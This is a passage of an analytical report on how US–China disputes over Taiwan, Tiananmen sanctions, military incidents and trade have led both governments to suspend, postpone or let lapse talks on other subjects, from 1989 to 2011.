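# Taiwan crises and trade wars as triggers for suspending US–China cooperation

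## How a dispute on one subject closes talks on another

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governed island that China claims as its territory. Three days after she landed, China suspended its talks with the United States on climate change.

Issue linkage is the political science term for one government making progress or contact on one subject depend on what another government does on a different subject. China and the United States have both done this for more than thirty years, mostly in disputes over Taiwan, sanctions or trade. The suspended talks have covered accidents at sea, nuclear arms, drug trafficking and climate. The two governments' official talks on artificial intelligence, which began in 2024, could be suspended in the same way.

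Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, distinguished linkage that one side extracts by threat from mutual linkage that leaves both sides better off. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, studied European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945, including failed ones, and found that adding a trade offer substantially raised the odds of agreement. Threats can also sustain cooperation. Lohmann (1997), in *Linkage Politics*, used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model in which each party gains by cheating but both do badly if both cheat. Cooperation survives in this model because a party that cheats today loses the other's cooperation tomorrow. If losing cooperation on one subject is too small a penalty to deter cheating, a government can threaten to withdraw cooperation on a second subject as well, but a dispute over either subject can then end cooperation on both.

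Washington and Beijing disagree about whether a dispute on one subject should affect talks on another. In September 2021 the US climate envoy, John Kerry, asked China to keep climate separate from other disputes. Foreign Minister Wang Yi replied that climate cooperation was an oasis that the surrounding desert could soon swallow, according to Reuters' *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out* (2021). But the White House had also stressed that summer that it was not seeking dialogue for its own sake, as the Carnegie Endowment (2021) noted. Two years later a Chinese spokesperson used almost the same words against Washington, which Foreign Policy's *Why Xi Is Ghosting Biden* (2023) quoted.

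### Four ways a channel stops

A channel is any standing means for two governments to talk, such as a dialogue, a working group, a hotline or a regular visit. It can stop in four ways, and news reports often don't distinguish between them.

A *suspension* is a halt that one side announces and ties to a stated grievance. China's halt to climate talks in 2022 is a clear example. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used "canceling" for three military channels and "suspending" for five civilian ones in its notice, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). Both count as suspensions here, and the difference mattered less in practice than the wording suggests, because the military talks later resumed.

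A *postponement* calls off one meeting or visit while the channel continues. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. In a *lapse*, the two governments stop meeting through a channel without announcing its end. The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed.

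The fourth way is to leave *calls unanswered*. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023) reported that after the US Air Force shot the balloon down, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called the Chinese defence minister on a hotline meant for such moments, and the minister did not pick up. Neither side had suspended the hotline.

The differences affect how easily talks can reopen. A suspension comes with a grievance, so the other side at least knows what to bargain over, whereas a lapse comes with none, and an official can blame a missed call on a busy schedule. Some cases fit none of the four types. In May 2026 Beijing was holding up a proposed visit by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, until President Trump decided on a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, according to a Financial Times account in The Standard's *Pentagon official's Beijing visit in doubt over $14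 billion US arms package* (2026). This was not a postponement, because China had never approved the visit.

Disputes rarely cut off all contact. The South China Morning Post's *China spells out 'obstacles' to resuming high-level military talks with the US* (2023) reported that China's defence ministry listed American arms sales, reconnaissance flights and sanctions on its minister as obstacles to top-level military talks, but insisted in the same briefing that military communication "has not stopped". These statements could both be true because lower-level and diplomatic contact continued.

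### Why cut talks that one may need

A government that breaks off talks loses them too, so it needs a reason to do so. Zhang (2023), in the *Introduction* to a book on Chinese coercion, classes breaking off talks as a diplomatic sanction and finds that its main benefit is reputational. Beijing fears that if it lets a challenge pass, other states will judge it weak and go further next time. It weighs this benefit against the economic cost of acting and the risk that other states will band together against it. Zhang expects China to accept high economic costs only over the most important issues, such as Taiwan and Tibet, and to prefer tools short of force when it fears a backlash. Of 67 cases of Chinese coercion between 1990 and 2020, nine were military, which fits the second expectation. However, those cases concern security disputes, so they are a poor guide to tariff wars, and Zhang does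 not try to measure whether coercion works.

Silence is also easy to impose. Wu (2025), in *Ghosting Diplomacy*, describes it as a covert punishment that usually follows what Beijing sees as a severe violation of its core interests. In the U.S.-China Nexus Podcast's *When Countries Ghost Each Other* (2026), Wu explained that economic sanctions take a lot of people to carry out, whereas leaders can stop answering on their own authority. They can also limit what they cut off. After Prime Minister David Cameron received the Dalai Lama in 2012, China suspended high-level contact with Britain for over a year, while trade and investment carried on much as before.

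Cutting talks punishes the other side for its act, and the punishment lasts until one side meets a condition or gives up. The best talks to cut are therefore the ones the other side wants more. Wu makes this point about 2022, when China cut military channels that Washington valued for avoiding misunderstandings.

Beijing may also regard military talks themselves as a favour to the Americans. *Why China Won't Talk* (2023), a Foreign Affairs essay by the China analyst Yun Sun, argues that Chinese officials see crisis communication as a safety net for US operations near China's coast, and believe American commanders will be more cautious without it. Colin Kahl, then a senior Pentagon official, interpreted Chinese behaviour similarly. In remarks quoted by the Washington Examiner, he said Beijing saw crisis lines as "an excuse for the United States to create more crises". Both are inferring motives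 from outside, and Kahl spoke for the side China was ignoring. Chinese ministries give a simpler explanation, that American conduct has spoiled the conditions for talks.

All this leaves a puzzle about arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing calls them intolerable, yet it has usually answered by freezing military exchanges and postponing visits. It punished France and the Netherlands harder for the same offence, and both gave way. Kastner, Reed and Chen (2013), in *Mostly Bark, Little Bite?*, built a small game to explain the mildness:

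1. The United States announces a sale of some size.
2. China lets it pass or threatens sanctions at a low, medium or high level.
3. Washington drops the sale or goes ahead.
4. If Washington goes ahead, China carries out the threat or backs down.

China cannot be sure whether a US administration cares strongly about Taiwan's security, because any administration gets some economic and political benefit from selling arms to Taiwan. Heavy sanctions would satisfy Chinese nationalists and make the sale more harmful to the United States. But if Washington sold the arms anyway, it would show how much harm it will accept for Taiwan's sake, which would strengthen Taiwan's bargaining position. Suspending talks also responds to the insult, with much less risk of turning the sale into proof of American commitment.

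### When the logic fails

Wu argues that refusing to talk has little effect on a government that does not want the talks. A White House that regarded climate talks as a waste of time would lose nothing if they were suspended.

Suspending talks also fails when the target wants the talks but wants the disputed act more. Kastner and colleagues expect pressure to work better if arms sales are mainly a payoff to defence contractors, since sanctions on those firms would create an American lobby against selling. If security drives the sales, pressure may only persuade Washington that Taiwan needs more help. Suspension can also fail because the demand is too big. Sun wrote in 2023 that Beijing wanted a smaller US military presence near China. American forces are still there, and in July 2026 a Pentagon official told an audience at the Chinese Embassy that communication between the two militaries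 was "stronger than it has been in years", according to Stars and Stripes (2026). If Sun was right about Beijing's aim, suspending talks did not achieve it.

Maller (2010) argues in *Diplomacy Derailed* that the sender also loses information about the target, the ability to communicate with it and influence over it, and that these losses can weaken other tools such as economic sanctions. Maller was writing about American policy, but nothing in the argument is specific to the United States.

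China's behaviour suggests that its willingness to talk depends on how likely it thinks war is. In the last months of Trump's first term, Chinese officers feared that he would start a war over Taiwan and sought out their American counterparts. The Chinese chief of staff, Li Zuocheng, spoke twice with General Mark Milley, who promised that the US would not launch a surprise attack. By 2023, Sun writes, Beijing thought war unlikely and believed it could safely refuse talks. So a government cuts crisis channels when it believes it will not need them soon. That belief can be wrong, and a small collision is harder to contain when the two sides are not talking.

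Suspending talks probably also becomes less effective with repetition. RSIS's *China's Use of Economic Punishment* (2026) finds that Chinese economic measures often failed to change policy, in places including Lithuania, South Korea and Australia, and that targets adapted to repeated use. That evidence concerns trade, but it seems likely that officials also learn to rely less on a dialogue that stops after every arms sale, which makes the threat to stop it weaker.

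Other countries may also object. Blinken said in 2022 that China should not hold global cooperation "hostage" and that cutting climate talks punished the world, as Dunya News' *China should not hold global concerns 'hostage'* (2022) reported. Beijing replied that it would keep working on climate through multilateral talks, which weakened the charge and limited what it had withdrawn.

### The Taiwan dispute in brief

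The Chinese civil war left two governments, the People's Republic of China in Beijing and the Republic of China, which retreated to Taiwan in 1949. The United States recognised the government in Taipei as China's until 1 January 1979, when it switched recognition to Beijing. The United States acknowledged but did not endorse the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, and has since kept formally unofficial relations with the island.

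US arms sales to Taiwan continued after Washington switched recognition to Beijing. Beijing had objected to them during the negotiations but agreed to normalize relations and leave the matter for later. In 1979 Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for the United States to supply Taiwan with enough defensive arms to protect itself and leaves the President and Congress to judge how much is enough. China then pressed for an end to the sales and hinted that it would downgrade relations. In a joint communiqué of 17 August 1982, as Kastner and colleagues recount, Washington agreed to reduce sales gradually and not to exceed the quality or quantity of recent years, but it set no end date. The Reagan administration then interpreted the limits loosely, adjusting the dollar totals for inflation and excluding technology transfers.

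American officials cite a law, and Chinese officials cite a promise that they say Washington has broken many times since. Beijing objects to the arms because they challenge its claim to sovereignty, which angers the public at home, and because they make Taiwan harder to coerce, both through the weapons themselves and through the American commitment they imply. Official visits also challenge that claim, because they treat Taiwan's leaders as a government. When Pelosi visited, the foreign ministry spoke of damage to China's "sovereignty and territorial integrity", in a statement that DW's *China imposes sanctions on Nancy Pelosi after Taiwan visit* (2022) quoted. The dispute keeps producing triggers because American law keeps the arms sales going and members of Congress keep visiting Taiwan.

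### Tariffs and export controls

A tariff is a tax on imports. The importer pays it, and the foreign seller loses business as prices rise. An export control bars companies from selling certain goods or technology to certain buyers, or requires them to apply for a licence, usually on grounds of national security. Tariffs are easy to answer in kind. When the United States taxed Chinese tyres in 2009, China quickly put tariffs on American car products and chicken. Tariffs are also easy to negotiate, since a rate can be raised or lowered by any amount. Export controls are harder to settle or answer. A buyer cannot get a chip that Washington refuses to license by offering more money, and China can retaliate in kind only where it controls something Americans need. Export controls also imply that the buyer is a security threat, so disputes over them spread more readily to subjects outside trade.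 This is only a tendency, and since 2025 negotiators have bargained over tariffs and export controls in the same rounds.

Zhang (2024), in *Just Do It*, finds that Beijing prefers to retaliate with vague economic sanctions that it can deny, because open ones may break World Trade Organization rules. It announces sanctions when it can plausibly invoke the national security exception, as it can over arms for Taiwan. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* (2026) warns that Beijing might also tie trade to Taiwan directly, using limited pressure to obtain American restraint over the island in return for economic concessions.

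### The channels at risk

Official channels between the two countries fall into six main kinds:

- Military channels include the Defense Policy Coordination Talks between the defence ministries, talks between regional commanders, hotlines, and the maritime safety talks under a 1998 agreement on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air.
- Arms control talks deal with nuclear weapons and their spread. The two governments held a round in Washington in November 2023, as Army Technology (2024) noted.
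- Law-enforcement cooperation covers drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants.
- Climate talks have run mostly through special envoys.
- Economic talks now centre on the rounds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng have led since 2025.
- AI talks are the newest kind, and in September 2026 they took place inside those economic rounds, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

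Serving officials conduct all of these talks, which diplomats call Track I. Scholars, former officials and company staff meet separately in unofficial talks, known as Track II. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) draws on one such dialogue, on AI and national security, in which the American R. David Edelman had taken part for seven years. Participants can test ideas and explain how their side thinks, but they cannot commit a government to anything. Track II talks are therefore a weak substitute for official ones, and a government looking for something painful to cut has less reason to cut them.

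## 1989 to 2001: sanctions, the Taiwan Strait crisis and two military incidents

### Washington's cutoff of June 1989

The United States made the first big cutoff of this period. In the 1980s it had sold arms to China because both governments saw the Soviet Union as the main threat. An American company supplied the Chinese army with 24 transport helicopters, and the US government agreed to four arms programmes, including one to provide new electronics for China's F-8 fighter.

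On 4 June 1989 Chinese troops killed pro-democracy demonstrators in and around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales and senior military visits the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service report *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2014). On 6 June Defense Secretary Dick Cheney called off visits by China's defence minister and navy commander. China's defence ministry protested this as interference in Chinese affairs, according to *Military Exchanges Between China and the U.S* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2000). Bush also announced a halt to high-level diplomatic exchanges.

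Bush broke that halt within a month. He first tried to telephone Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, and then secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, and the diplomat Lawrence Eagleburger to Beijing. ChinaFile's *The Other Tiananmen Papers* describes these efforts using declassified White House records. The records, listed in ChinaFile's *U.S.-China Diplomacy After Tiananmen*, include a memorandum of Scowcroft's conversation with Deng on 2 July and a letter from Bush to Deng on 21 July.

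Scowcroft went again in December, this time openly, though the Chinese government announced the visit only after his plane had landed. A CNN report then prompted the White House to admit the July trip. Its spokesman said Scowcroft had gone to convey American shock at the violence, according to Los Angeles Times' *2nd Secret Trip to China*. That was hard to reconcile with Scowcroft's toast to his hosts in December, when he said he had come to "seek new areas of agreement". Senator George Mitchell, a Democrat, accused Bush of kowtowing, and some Republicans were also unhappy, as Los Angeles Times' *Bush Assailed by Democrats on China Initiative* reported. The public suspension did not stop Bush from talking to Deng, but it made the talks embarrassing when they were revealed.

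Ordinary contact took years to return. President Bill Clinton began to re-engage China's leaders in autumn 1993, and a Pentagon official visited Beijing that November. In January 1994 the two governments revived their Joint Economic Committee, dormant since 1989, according to *China-U.S. Relations*, a Congressional Research Service chronology (Dumbaugh, 2000). Defense Secretary William Perry went to Beijing that October. Clinton had also said in May 1993 that he would consider human rights when deciding whether to renew China's normal tariff treatment the following year. A year later he renewed it, although he acknowledged that China had not made the progress he had asked for.

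The arms ban was still in force when Kan wrote in 2014. Congress had put it into law in February 1990, so lifting it altogether would have required a vote in Congress, whereas a president could restart meetings on his own authority. Section 902 of that year's foreign relations act stops the government from licensing exports of weapons and crime control equipment to China unless the president grants a waiver in the national interest. Presidents have granted waivers case by case, for example for commercial satellites in 1996. China itself cancelled the F-8 programme in April 1990, and Bush closed all four arms programmes in December 1992.

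### Lee Teng-hui's visa

Lee Teng-hui, the president of Taiwan, wanted to give a speech at Cornell University, where he had studied. In 1994 an institute funded by his party, the Kuomintang, signed a three-year, $4.5 million contract with a Washington lobbying firm, which concentrated on Congress. *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War* (Gunness and Saunders 2022), which draws partly on interviews with former American and Taiwanese officials, treats this campaign as a main cause of what followed. The House of Representatives voted 396–0 in favour of letting Lee come on 2 May 1995, and the Senate voted 97–1 in favour three days later. The votes did not bind Clinton, and in April Secretary of State Warren Christopher had told the Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, that a visa would be inconsistent with Washington's unofficial relations with Taiwan. Clinton nevertheless approved the visit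 on 22 May.

For Beijing the visa was the latest in a series of changes. In 1992 Bush had approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, and in 1994 Clinton had raised the level at which American officials could deal with Taiwanese ones. Chinese analysts told Ross (2000), in *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation*, that they feared the trend would encourage Lee to declare independence. China's response grew over two months:

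- **22 May:** The Chinese air force commander, Yu Zhenwu, ended a tour of the United States five days early.
- **26 May:** China postponed a visit to Washington by its defence minister, Chi Haotian.
- **28 May:** China put off talks on nuclear cooperation and on limiting the spread of missile technology, along with visits by two US officials, as Los Angeles Times' *China Halts Talks With U.S. Over Taiwan Dispute* reported.
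- **9 June:** Lee spoke at Cornell and repeatedly used the phrase "Republic of China on Taiwan".
- **16 June:** China recalled its ambassador, Li Daoyu.
- **21–24 July:** China fired six ballistic missiles into the sea north-east of Taiwan.

Beijing also stopped visits at vice-ministerial level and above and, according to Ross, suspended talks on human rights. The foreign ministry used the word "postpone" for the missile and nuclear talks, but it tied the halt to a grievance and gave no new date, so this report treats the halt as a suspension.

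Observers disagreed about how harsh this was. A Reuters report in The Independent, *Peking punishes US over Lee* (1995), called the halt to the missile and nuclear talks China's strongest retaliation so far. Western diplomats in Beijing thought the response relatively mild, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Class Reunion That Might Shake US Ties With China*. Both judgements are reasonable. Suspending the talks did China little harm, but Beijing had chosen talks that mattered to the Clinton administration, which badly wanted China to stop spreading missile technology.

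### What the 1995 freeze left open

Military contact at lower levels continued, although in August China expelled two US Air Force attachés whom it accused of spying. According to Kan, the commander of China's Guangzhou military region visited Hawaii at the end of that month and met Perry at a ceremony for the fiftieth anniversary of the end of the Second World War. In September, teams from an American military mapping agency were in China to set up satellite tracking stations. In October, the president of the US National Defense University toured the satellite control centre at Xi'an, which no American had seen before.

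The foreign ministers also kept meeting. On 1 August, about a week after the last missile, Christopher met Qian in Brunei and gave him a confidential letter from Clinton to President Jiang Zemin. According to Ross, Clinton repeated earlier assurances that the United States opposed Taiwanese independence and did not support Taiwan's membership of the United Nations. Christopher added that future visits by Taiwan's leaders would be personal, unofficial and rare. But China wanted a promise that there would be no further visits, and a new joint communiqué about Taiwan to follow the existing three.

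Peter Tarnoff, a senior State Department official, continued the negotiations in Beijing in late August, and the two sides began to bargain over a meeting between their presidents. China wanted a state visit to Washington but got a meeting in New York on 24 October, which the Americans called unofficial. The Chinese ambassador returned to Washington, and China agreed to resume military dialogue.

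Ross and Qian give different accounts of who gave way. Ross writes that Washington refused to discuss another communiqué and told China to move past the Taiwan issue or do without a summit, and that China gave way. Qian even told Christopher that China would suspend its nuclear energy assistance to Iran. Ross explains that China wanted calm relations with Washington while it put pressure on Taiwan before the island's December elections. Qian wrote in his later memoir, which Gunness and Saunders cite, that Tarnoff offered concrete limits on future transit visits, which basically satisfied Beijing. Ross's account looks stronger, because Qian said publicly in October 1995 that the two sides had not reached a complete agreement, and a retired minister has an obvious reason to remember a negotiation as a success.

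### The missiles of March 1996

The resumed talks did not prevent the next round of military pressure, and each government still misjudged how the other would react. Assistant Secretary of Defense Joseph Nye arrived in Beijing in mid-November to restart the military dialogue. On 15 November, while he was there, China began exercises that included a mock landing on an island held by Taiwan. Nye privately told Chinese officials that such exercises were counterproductive, but the US government did not protest publicly. In the December elections the Kuomintang kept its majority by only two seats, which Chinese leaders took as a sign that pressure worked. According to Ross, they also read the lack of public American protest as indifference and decided that the next exercises would have to be more alarming.

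Taiwan was to hold its first democratic presidential election on 23 March 1996. On 8 March China fired three missiles into waters close to Keelung and Kaohsiung, Taiwan's main northern and southern ports, and fired a fourth on 13 March. The first launches came in the early morning, when it was still 7 March in Washington. Liu Huaqiu, a senior Chinese foreign affairs official, was there for prearranged talks with Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser. Perry joined them for dinner that evening, after the launches, and warned Liu of "grave consequences" if China attacked Taiwan. Liu said China had no intention of using force.

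American intelligence agencies broadly agreed that this was a show of force. But Perry, Lake and Christopher thought doing nothing would damage American credibility in Asia, and on 9 March they recommended sending two carrier battle groups, each an aircraft carrier with its escorts. Clinton agreed. USS *Independence* took up a position east of Taiwan, and USS *Nimitz* sailed slowly from the Persian Gulf to waters near the Philippines. The administration kept both carriers out of the Taiwan Strait because it thought sending them there would be too provocative.

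Both governments were now suspending contacts. On 22 March, according to Dumbaugh, Perry postponed a visit to the United States by Chi Haotian, the minister whose trip China had put off ten months earlier. In its history, the Chinese foreign ministry blames this second postponement on American "gross interference" during the exercises and does not mention Perry.

Some contact continued even then. Stephen Joseph, the Pentagon's head of health affairs, visited China from 9 to 17 March and signed a memorandum on medical exchanges with a Chinese general. A US Navy ship had called at Shanghai five weeks earlier, and American mapping staff were back in China in April. Kan does not explain why these contacts survived. They were technical and attracted little publicity, so cancelling them would have sent a weaker signal than cancelling a minister's trip.

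Lee won the election with 54 percent of the vote, and many observers thought Chinese attacks on him had helped. Gunness and Saunders judge that China failed to build support for candidates who favoured unification, though Ross argues that it did halt the drift in American policy and make the risks of independence clear to Taiwan. Both accounts give far more weight to the missiles than to the suspended talks. The crisis therefore provides little evidence of what a suspension could achieve without military pressure.

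### Recovery and the maritime safety agreement

Lake travelled to Beijing in July 1996, and later that month the two governments announced a series of high-level visits, including one by Chi. In August the Pentagon announced that it would sell Taiwan $420 million of military equipment, including Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. China objected sharply but went ahead with the visits. Clinton and Jiang met in Manila in November and agreed to exchange state visits. Chi reached Washington in December, more than eighteen months after China first postponed his trip.

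During Chi's visit the Pentagon gave the Chinese side a draft agreement on maritime safety. In October 1994 an American carrier group in the Yellow Sea had tracked a Chinese nuclear submarine, and China had sent fighters towards the American aircraft following it. Chinese officials later warned a US naval attaché over dinner that their forces would open fire if it happened again. The agreement was meant to make such encounters safer, though Kan does not say that this one led to it.

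During Jiang's state visit in October 1997, he and Clinton agreed to hold regular defence talks. At the first round in December, officials initialled the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Defense Secretary William Cohen signed it in Beijing in January 1998, and the first full meeting took place there that July. The agreement provided for talks but set no rules for how ships and aircraft should behave when they met.

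In Shanghai in the summer of 1998, Clinton said publicly that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, "two Chinas", or Taiwan's membership of international bodies that require statehood. He had given similar assurances in a confidential letter in 1995, and China had complained that they were not enough. The memory of the missiles may have influenced him, but by then relations were good and the suspended talks had long since resumed.

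### The Belgrade embassy bombing

The next suspension followed a military incident unrelated to Taiwan. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington said it had mistaken the building for a military supply facility, and Clinton apologised, but Beijing did not accept that the bombing was a mistake. Protesters attacked American diplomatic buildings in China and burned a building at the consulate in Chengdu.

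On 10 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it was postponing high-level military exchanges. China also postponed consultations on weapons proliferation and international security, according to RFE/RL. Diamond (1999) reported in *China Hints at Possible Talks With U.S. Military* that the halted military contacts included regular meetings of senior officers, port calls and officer education. China refused to let US Navy ships into Hong Kong until September.

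As in 1996, technical contact continued during the dispute. A Chinese delegation that included military officers was in the United States from 9 to 20 May to discuss air traffic control. On 18 May, eleven days after the bombing, Americans briefed the delegation at Edwards Air Force Base.

New trouble over Taiwan arose while the senior military talks were suspended. In July Lee described relations between Taiwan and the mainland as "special state-to-state ties", and Chinese fighters crossed the centre line of the Taiwan Strait. Kan credits an earthquake in Taiwan on 21 September with defusing the tension.

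In July the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the Chinese casualties of the bombing. By November Cohen was saying that China had signalled it was willing to reopen military contacts, and a Pentagon delegation went to Beijing to discuss how. In January 2000 a Chinese general, Xiong Guangkai, came to Washington for defence talks, and the two sides agreed on a programme of visits for the year. BBC News linked the thaw to a $28 million American payment for the damaged embassy and to a bilateral deal on China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Kan, however, records that Congress provided the $28 million in legislation for the 2001 fiscal year, so in January 2000 China probably had only a promise of the money. The second full meeting of the maritime safety talks took place in Hawaii that spring, almost two years after the first.

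### The EP-3 collision

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese F-8 fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China held the 24 crew members for eleven days. Jiang demanded an apology and compensation. American officials blamed the Chinese military, which they said had been intercepting reconnaissance flights aggressively since December 2000. The maritime safety talks, a working group of which had met in China that same month, gave officers a place to discuss dangerous flying but did not prevent the collision.

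This time the Pentagon cut back contact. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was already reviewing military exchanges with China because he doubted that the United States learned as much from them as China did. A Defense Department memo of 30 April set out a suspension, but the White House objected. Rumsfeld then required case-by-case approval of contacts. He also ruled out visits to China by US ships and aircraft, and told reporters in May that "it really wasn't business as usual". This looked much like a partial suspension, but Rumsfeld named no condition that China could meet to end it. The restrictions remained after China let the Americans remove the damaged plane in July.

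The maritime safety talks, which were meant to deal with accidents of this kind, continued. Officers held a special meeting in Guam on 14 and 15 September 2001 to discuss how to avoid another collision. A working group met in Beijing in December, and a full meeting followed in Shanghai in April 2002.

Everything else resumed gradually, and the two governments did not always agree on whether it had resumed. When Vice President Hu Jintao visited the Pentagon in spring 2002, Chinese media reported a consensus to resume military exchanges, but the Pentagon said only that officials would discuss how to proceed. Presidents George W. Bush and Jiang met in Texas that October, an American destroyer visited Qingdao in November, and the regular defence talks resumed in December after a two-year gap. In September 2005, Admiral William Fallon, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, still described contact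 between the two militaries as "exceedingly limited". Rumsfeld made his first visit to China as defence secretary the following month.

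## 2008 to 2011: military exchanges suspended over arms sales to Taiwan

Before selling Taiwan major weapons, a president must notify Congress, which then has 30 days to block the sale. In these years Beijing protested when Congress was notified, long before any weapons arrived. After notices in September and November 2007, China refused some military exchanges, including a maritime safety meeting due that October. It also turned away US Navy ships from Hong Kong, including two minesweepers trying to refuel ahead of a storm and the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*, whose crew had planned to meet their families there for Thanksgiving. But Kan records that Defense Secretary Robert Gates visited Beijing that November and won agreement to a defence hotline that Washington had long wanted.

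Three larger packages followed. The contents and values in this table come from *Taiwan* (Kan, 2014), a Congressional Research Service report on the arms sales.

| | October 2008 | January 2010 | September 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total value** | $6.46 billion | $6.39 billion | $5.85 billion |
| **Main contents** | 330 Patriot PAC-3 missiles, 30 Apache attack helicopters, anti-ship and anti-tank missiles, radar aircraft upgrades, spare parts | 60 Black Hawk helicopters, 114 PAC-3 missiles, support for a military communications network, two minehunting ships, training missiles | Upgrade of 145 F-16A/B fighters, F-16 pilot training, spare parts |
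| **What China said** | Officers called arms sales an "obstacle" to military ties | Ministries announced cuts to military and security talks and threatened sanctions on the sellers | Officers again called arms sales an "obstacle" |
| **What China cut** | Some military meetings and port visits, non-proliferation talks | Senior military visits, vice-ministerial talks on security, arms control and non-proliferation | A visit by the US Pacific commander, an army band tour, two joint exercises |
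| **When contact resumed** | Defense Policy Coordination Talks, 27–28 February 2009 | Diplomatic talks in March 2010, Gates's visit in January 2011 | Asia-Pacific talks on 11 October 2011, senior defence talks on 7 December |

The values given for the arms sales are maximums. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office in the United States* (2008), a notice named after Taiwan's unofficial embassy, put the 330 PAC-3 missiles at up to $3.1 billion if Taiwan exercised every option. PAC-3s shoot down incoming missiles, and China had a growing number of missiles aimed at Taiwan.

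### Bush's delay and the 2008 package

For most of 2008 President George W. Bush held back eight arms programmes worth $12–13 billion. Admiral Timothy Keating, the US commander in the Pacific, said in July that the policy was to freeze sales, and reportedly confirmed that he had discussed China's objections with Chinese officials. The administration denied any freeze. Some members of Congress suspected Bush of deferring to Beijing, but the timing of Taiwan's talks with the mainland may also explain the delay. Taiwan's new president, Ma Ying-jeou, had reopened the talks in June, and both his government and Bush's worried about announcing arms sales during the first round.

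Bush notified Congress of the arms sales on 3 October, the last day of its session. Hammond-Chambers (2008), in *Taiwan Congressional Notifications Released*, pointed out that Bush had sent only six of the eight programmes. Bush left out the Black Hawk helicopters and a submarine design, and reduced the PAC-3 order.

China then cancelled or postponed several meetings, which a Pentagon spokesman called "continued politicization" of military contacts. David Sedney, a Pentagon official, visited Beijing in December 2008 but failed to restart the suspended exchanges. The two navies still coordinated operations against pirates off Somalia in January 2009. Sedney returned in late February for the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and called his meetings "the best set of talks" he had experienced. Within a week, Chinese ships and aircraft were harassing two unarmed American surveillance ships in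 the Yellow Sea and the South China Sea.

Relations between the militaries still improved that year. In October General Xu Caihou, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands China's armed forces, came to Washington. He and Gates agreed on a programme of exchanges, including visits in 2010 by Gates, by Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and by the Chinese chief of staff, Chen Bingde.

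### Why the 2010 sale drew the strongest response

President Barack Obama notified Congress of five programmes of arms sales to Taiwan on 29 January 2010. The next day China's defence ministry said it would suspend scheduled military visits, and a Chinese general summoned the American military attaché to protest (Li, Hou and Xie, *China suspends military visits with US*, 2010). The foreign ministry said that China would "partially halt" military exchanges and call off vice-ministerial talks on strategic security, arms control and non-proliferation (The Washington Times, 2010). It also threatened sanctions on the companies selling the arms. On 2 February a ministry spokesman said the sale would "inevitably affect" cooperation on some major regional and international issues (Arms Control Association, *U.S.-Taiwan Arms Deal Angers China*).

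The defence ministry also said that Chen had called off his visit to the United States. Three weeks later, Mullen said he knew of no ongoing military activity that had been stopped. Both statements could be true, because the two sides had agreed on the senior visits without fixing dates, so China could call them off without cancelling much that was scheduled.

The public threat to companies was new. In Business Recorder's *China suspends military exchanges with US* (2010), Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt of the International Crisis Group called the response the strongest in recent years and suggested that Beijing wanted to see how Obama would react. But the threat remained vague. Kan names only Boeing and General Electric as possible targets with civilian business in China, and notes that sanctions could have hurt China's own trade. The Chinese embassy in Washington called an executive of one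 American defence company on a personal phone one weekend with an implied warning. The company told the embassy to take its complaints to the State Department and reported the call to the department.

The package does not explain why Beijing was angrier than in 2008, since it cost slightly less and again left out submarines and the new F-16C/D fighters that Taiwan wanted. Jeffrey Bader, Obama's senior adviser on East Asia, pointed out the omissions to the Chinese ambassador the day after the notice. The ambassador said he had noticed them and that they would soften China's reaction.

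Kan's explanation is that American delays had led China increasingly to expect a compromise. Bush had waited for most of 2008, and Obama had sent Congress no major government-to-government sales to Taiwan in 2009. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) suspected that the Obama administration had delayed the package in the hope that China would support stronger sanctions on Iran, although no official would admit it. If so, Washington had itself linked the sale to Iran and given Beijing a reason to think the sale was negotiable. Each president also held back his programmes and announced them all on one day, which gave China one very large sale to protest against instead of several smaller ones.

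Gates had hoped to visit Beijing in June after a security conference in Singapore, but China told him the timing was "not convenient", according to VOA. He told reporters that the Chinese military was "significantly less interested" in ties with the United States than China's political leaders were. At the conference, General Ma Xiaotian, a deputy chief of staff, said China had suspended military contacts only at the highest level, The Hindu reported.

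Arms sales may not have been the only reason China turned Gates away. On 20 May South Korea had announced that North Korea, China's ally, had sunk a South Korean warship and killed 46 sailors. A visit by the American defence secretary two weeks later would have been awkward for Beijing, and Kan suggests that China may have found it useful to blame the arms sales instead. China's defence minister, Liang Guanglie, later said the problem was timing. A senior American official quoted by Arab News speculated that the refusal was still a reaction to the sale.

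### Contacts that continued in 2010

China let the aircraft carrier USS *Nimitz* visit Hong Kong in February 2010, weeks after the sale, although it had turned away the *Kitty Hawk* in 2007. China postponed Deputy Secretary of State James Steinberg's February meetings in Beijing, but he held them in early March. In April a Pentagon official went to Beijing to discuss Americans missing since the Korean War. China still refused some minor contacts, including visits by students from the US National War College.

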